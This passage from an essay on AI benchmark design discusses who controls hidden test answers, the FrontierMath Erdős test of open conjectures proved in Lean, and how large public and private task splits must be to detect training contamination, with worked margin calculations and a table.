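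A custodian also needs control over what it holds. Epoch withheld the FrontierMath holdout solutions from OpenAI, but OpenAI owned the problems and could decide who else saw them. An outside auditor would have needed OpenAI's permission to look for the errors that Epoch eventually found.

Some tests need no hidden answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. There is no answer key to leak, and anyone can check a successful proof. Earlier papers may still contain most of a solution, and once somebody publishes a proof, that problem becomes an ordinary public question. The problems are also very hard. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two of the 68, with a budget of $300 per problem,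 and if most models solve none, the test can't rank them.

### How many tasks to release

ExpertCrowd-SWE's split of 24 public and 76 private tasks is meant to let people inspect the benchmark while protecting most of it. The split could also reveal contamination, because a future model trained on the public tasks should do better on those than on the private ones. Whether anyone would notice the difference depends on the number of tasks.

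Suppose first that each task is independent and a model either passes or fails it. If the model's true success rate on both parts is *p*, and there are *m* public and *n* private tasks, chance alone will keep the gap between the two scores below

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*))

about 95% of the time. For a model near 50%, with 24 public and 76 private tasks, this is 1.96 × √(0.25 × (1/24 + 1/76)), or about 23 percentage points. A model could score 65% on the public tasks and 45% on the private ones without giving anyone good grounds to accuse its developer.

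If training on the public tasks truly added 23 points, the measured gap would exceed the threshold only about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 33 points for the gap to exceed the threshold 80% of the time.

Other splits give these thresholds for a model near 50%:

| Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 76 | 23 points |
| 50 | 50 | 20 points |
| 24 | 976 | 20 points |
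| 100 | 300 | 11 points |
| 200 | 200 | 10 points |

With 24 of the 100 tasks public, exposing 26 more would lower the smallest detectable gap between the public and private scores by only about three points. Writing 900 more private tasks would help just as little, because the score on 24 public tasks would remain imprecise. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 200 public and 200 private tasks.

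ExpertCrowd-SWE does better than this in practice because partial credit and averaging five attempts at each task reduce the variation between tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues report 95% margins of between 3.3 and 5.5 points for scores over all 100 tasks. If the tasks in both parts vary equally, the corresponding threshold for a public–private gap is between 8 and 13 points. More attempts wouldn't lower this threshold much, since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

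A gap above the threshold could still mean that the released tasks were easier. The owner can prepare for this now by publishing separate public and private scores for the seven models it has already tested, none of which should have been able to train on the released tasks. If those models score 5 points higher on the public tasks and a later model scores 20 points higher, about 15 points need another explanation. This comparison has its own margin, which would be about 13 points with a single earlier model as the reference, judging by how much Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ from task to task. A difference of 15 points would therefore only just count as evidence.

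The 76 hidden tasks are also not fully private, because Vrdoljak and colleagues ran the models through the model developers' servers, which received the wording of every task and any code the model read. The models couldn't open the files containing the reference solutions and grading software, so a developer who logged the tasks would still have to write and check its own solutions before training on them. That training would improve its model's scores on public and private tasks alike, so the gap between the two scores wouldn't reveal the training. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to add tasks over time and retire some of the public ones. To detect training on logged tasks, they would also need to compare each model's scores on hidden tasks its developer could have trained it on with its scores on tasks that no developer has yet received.
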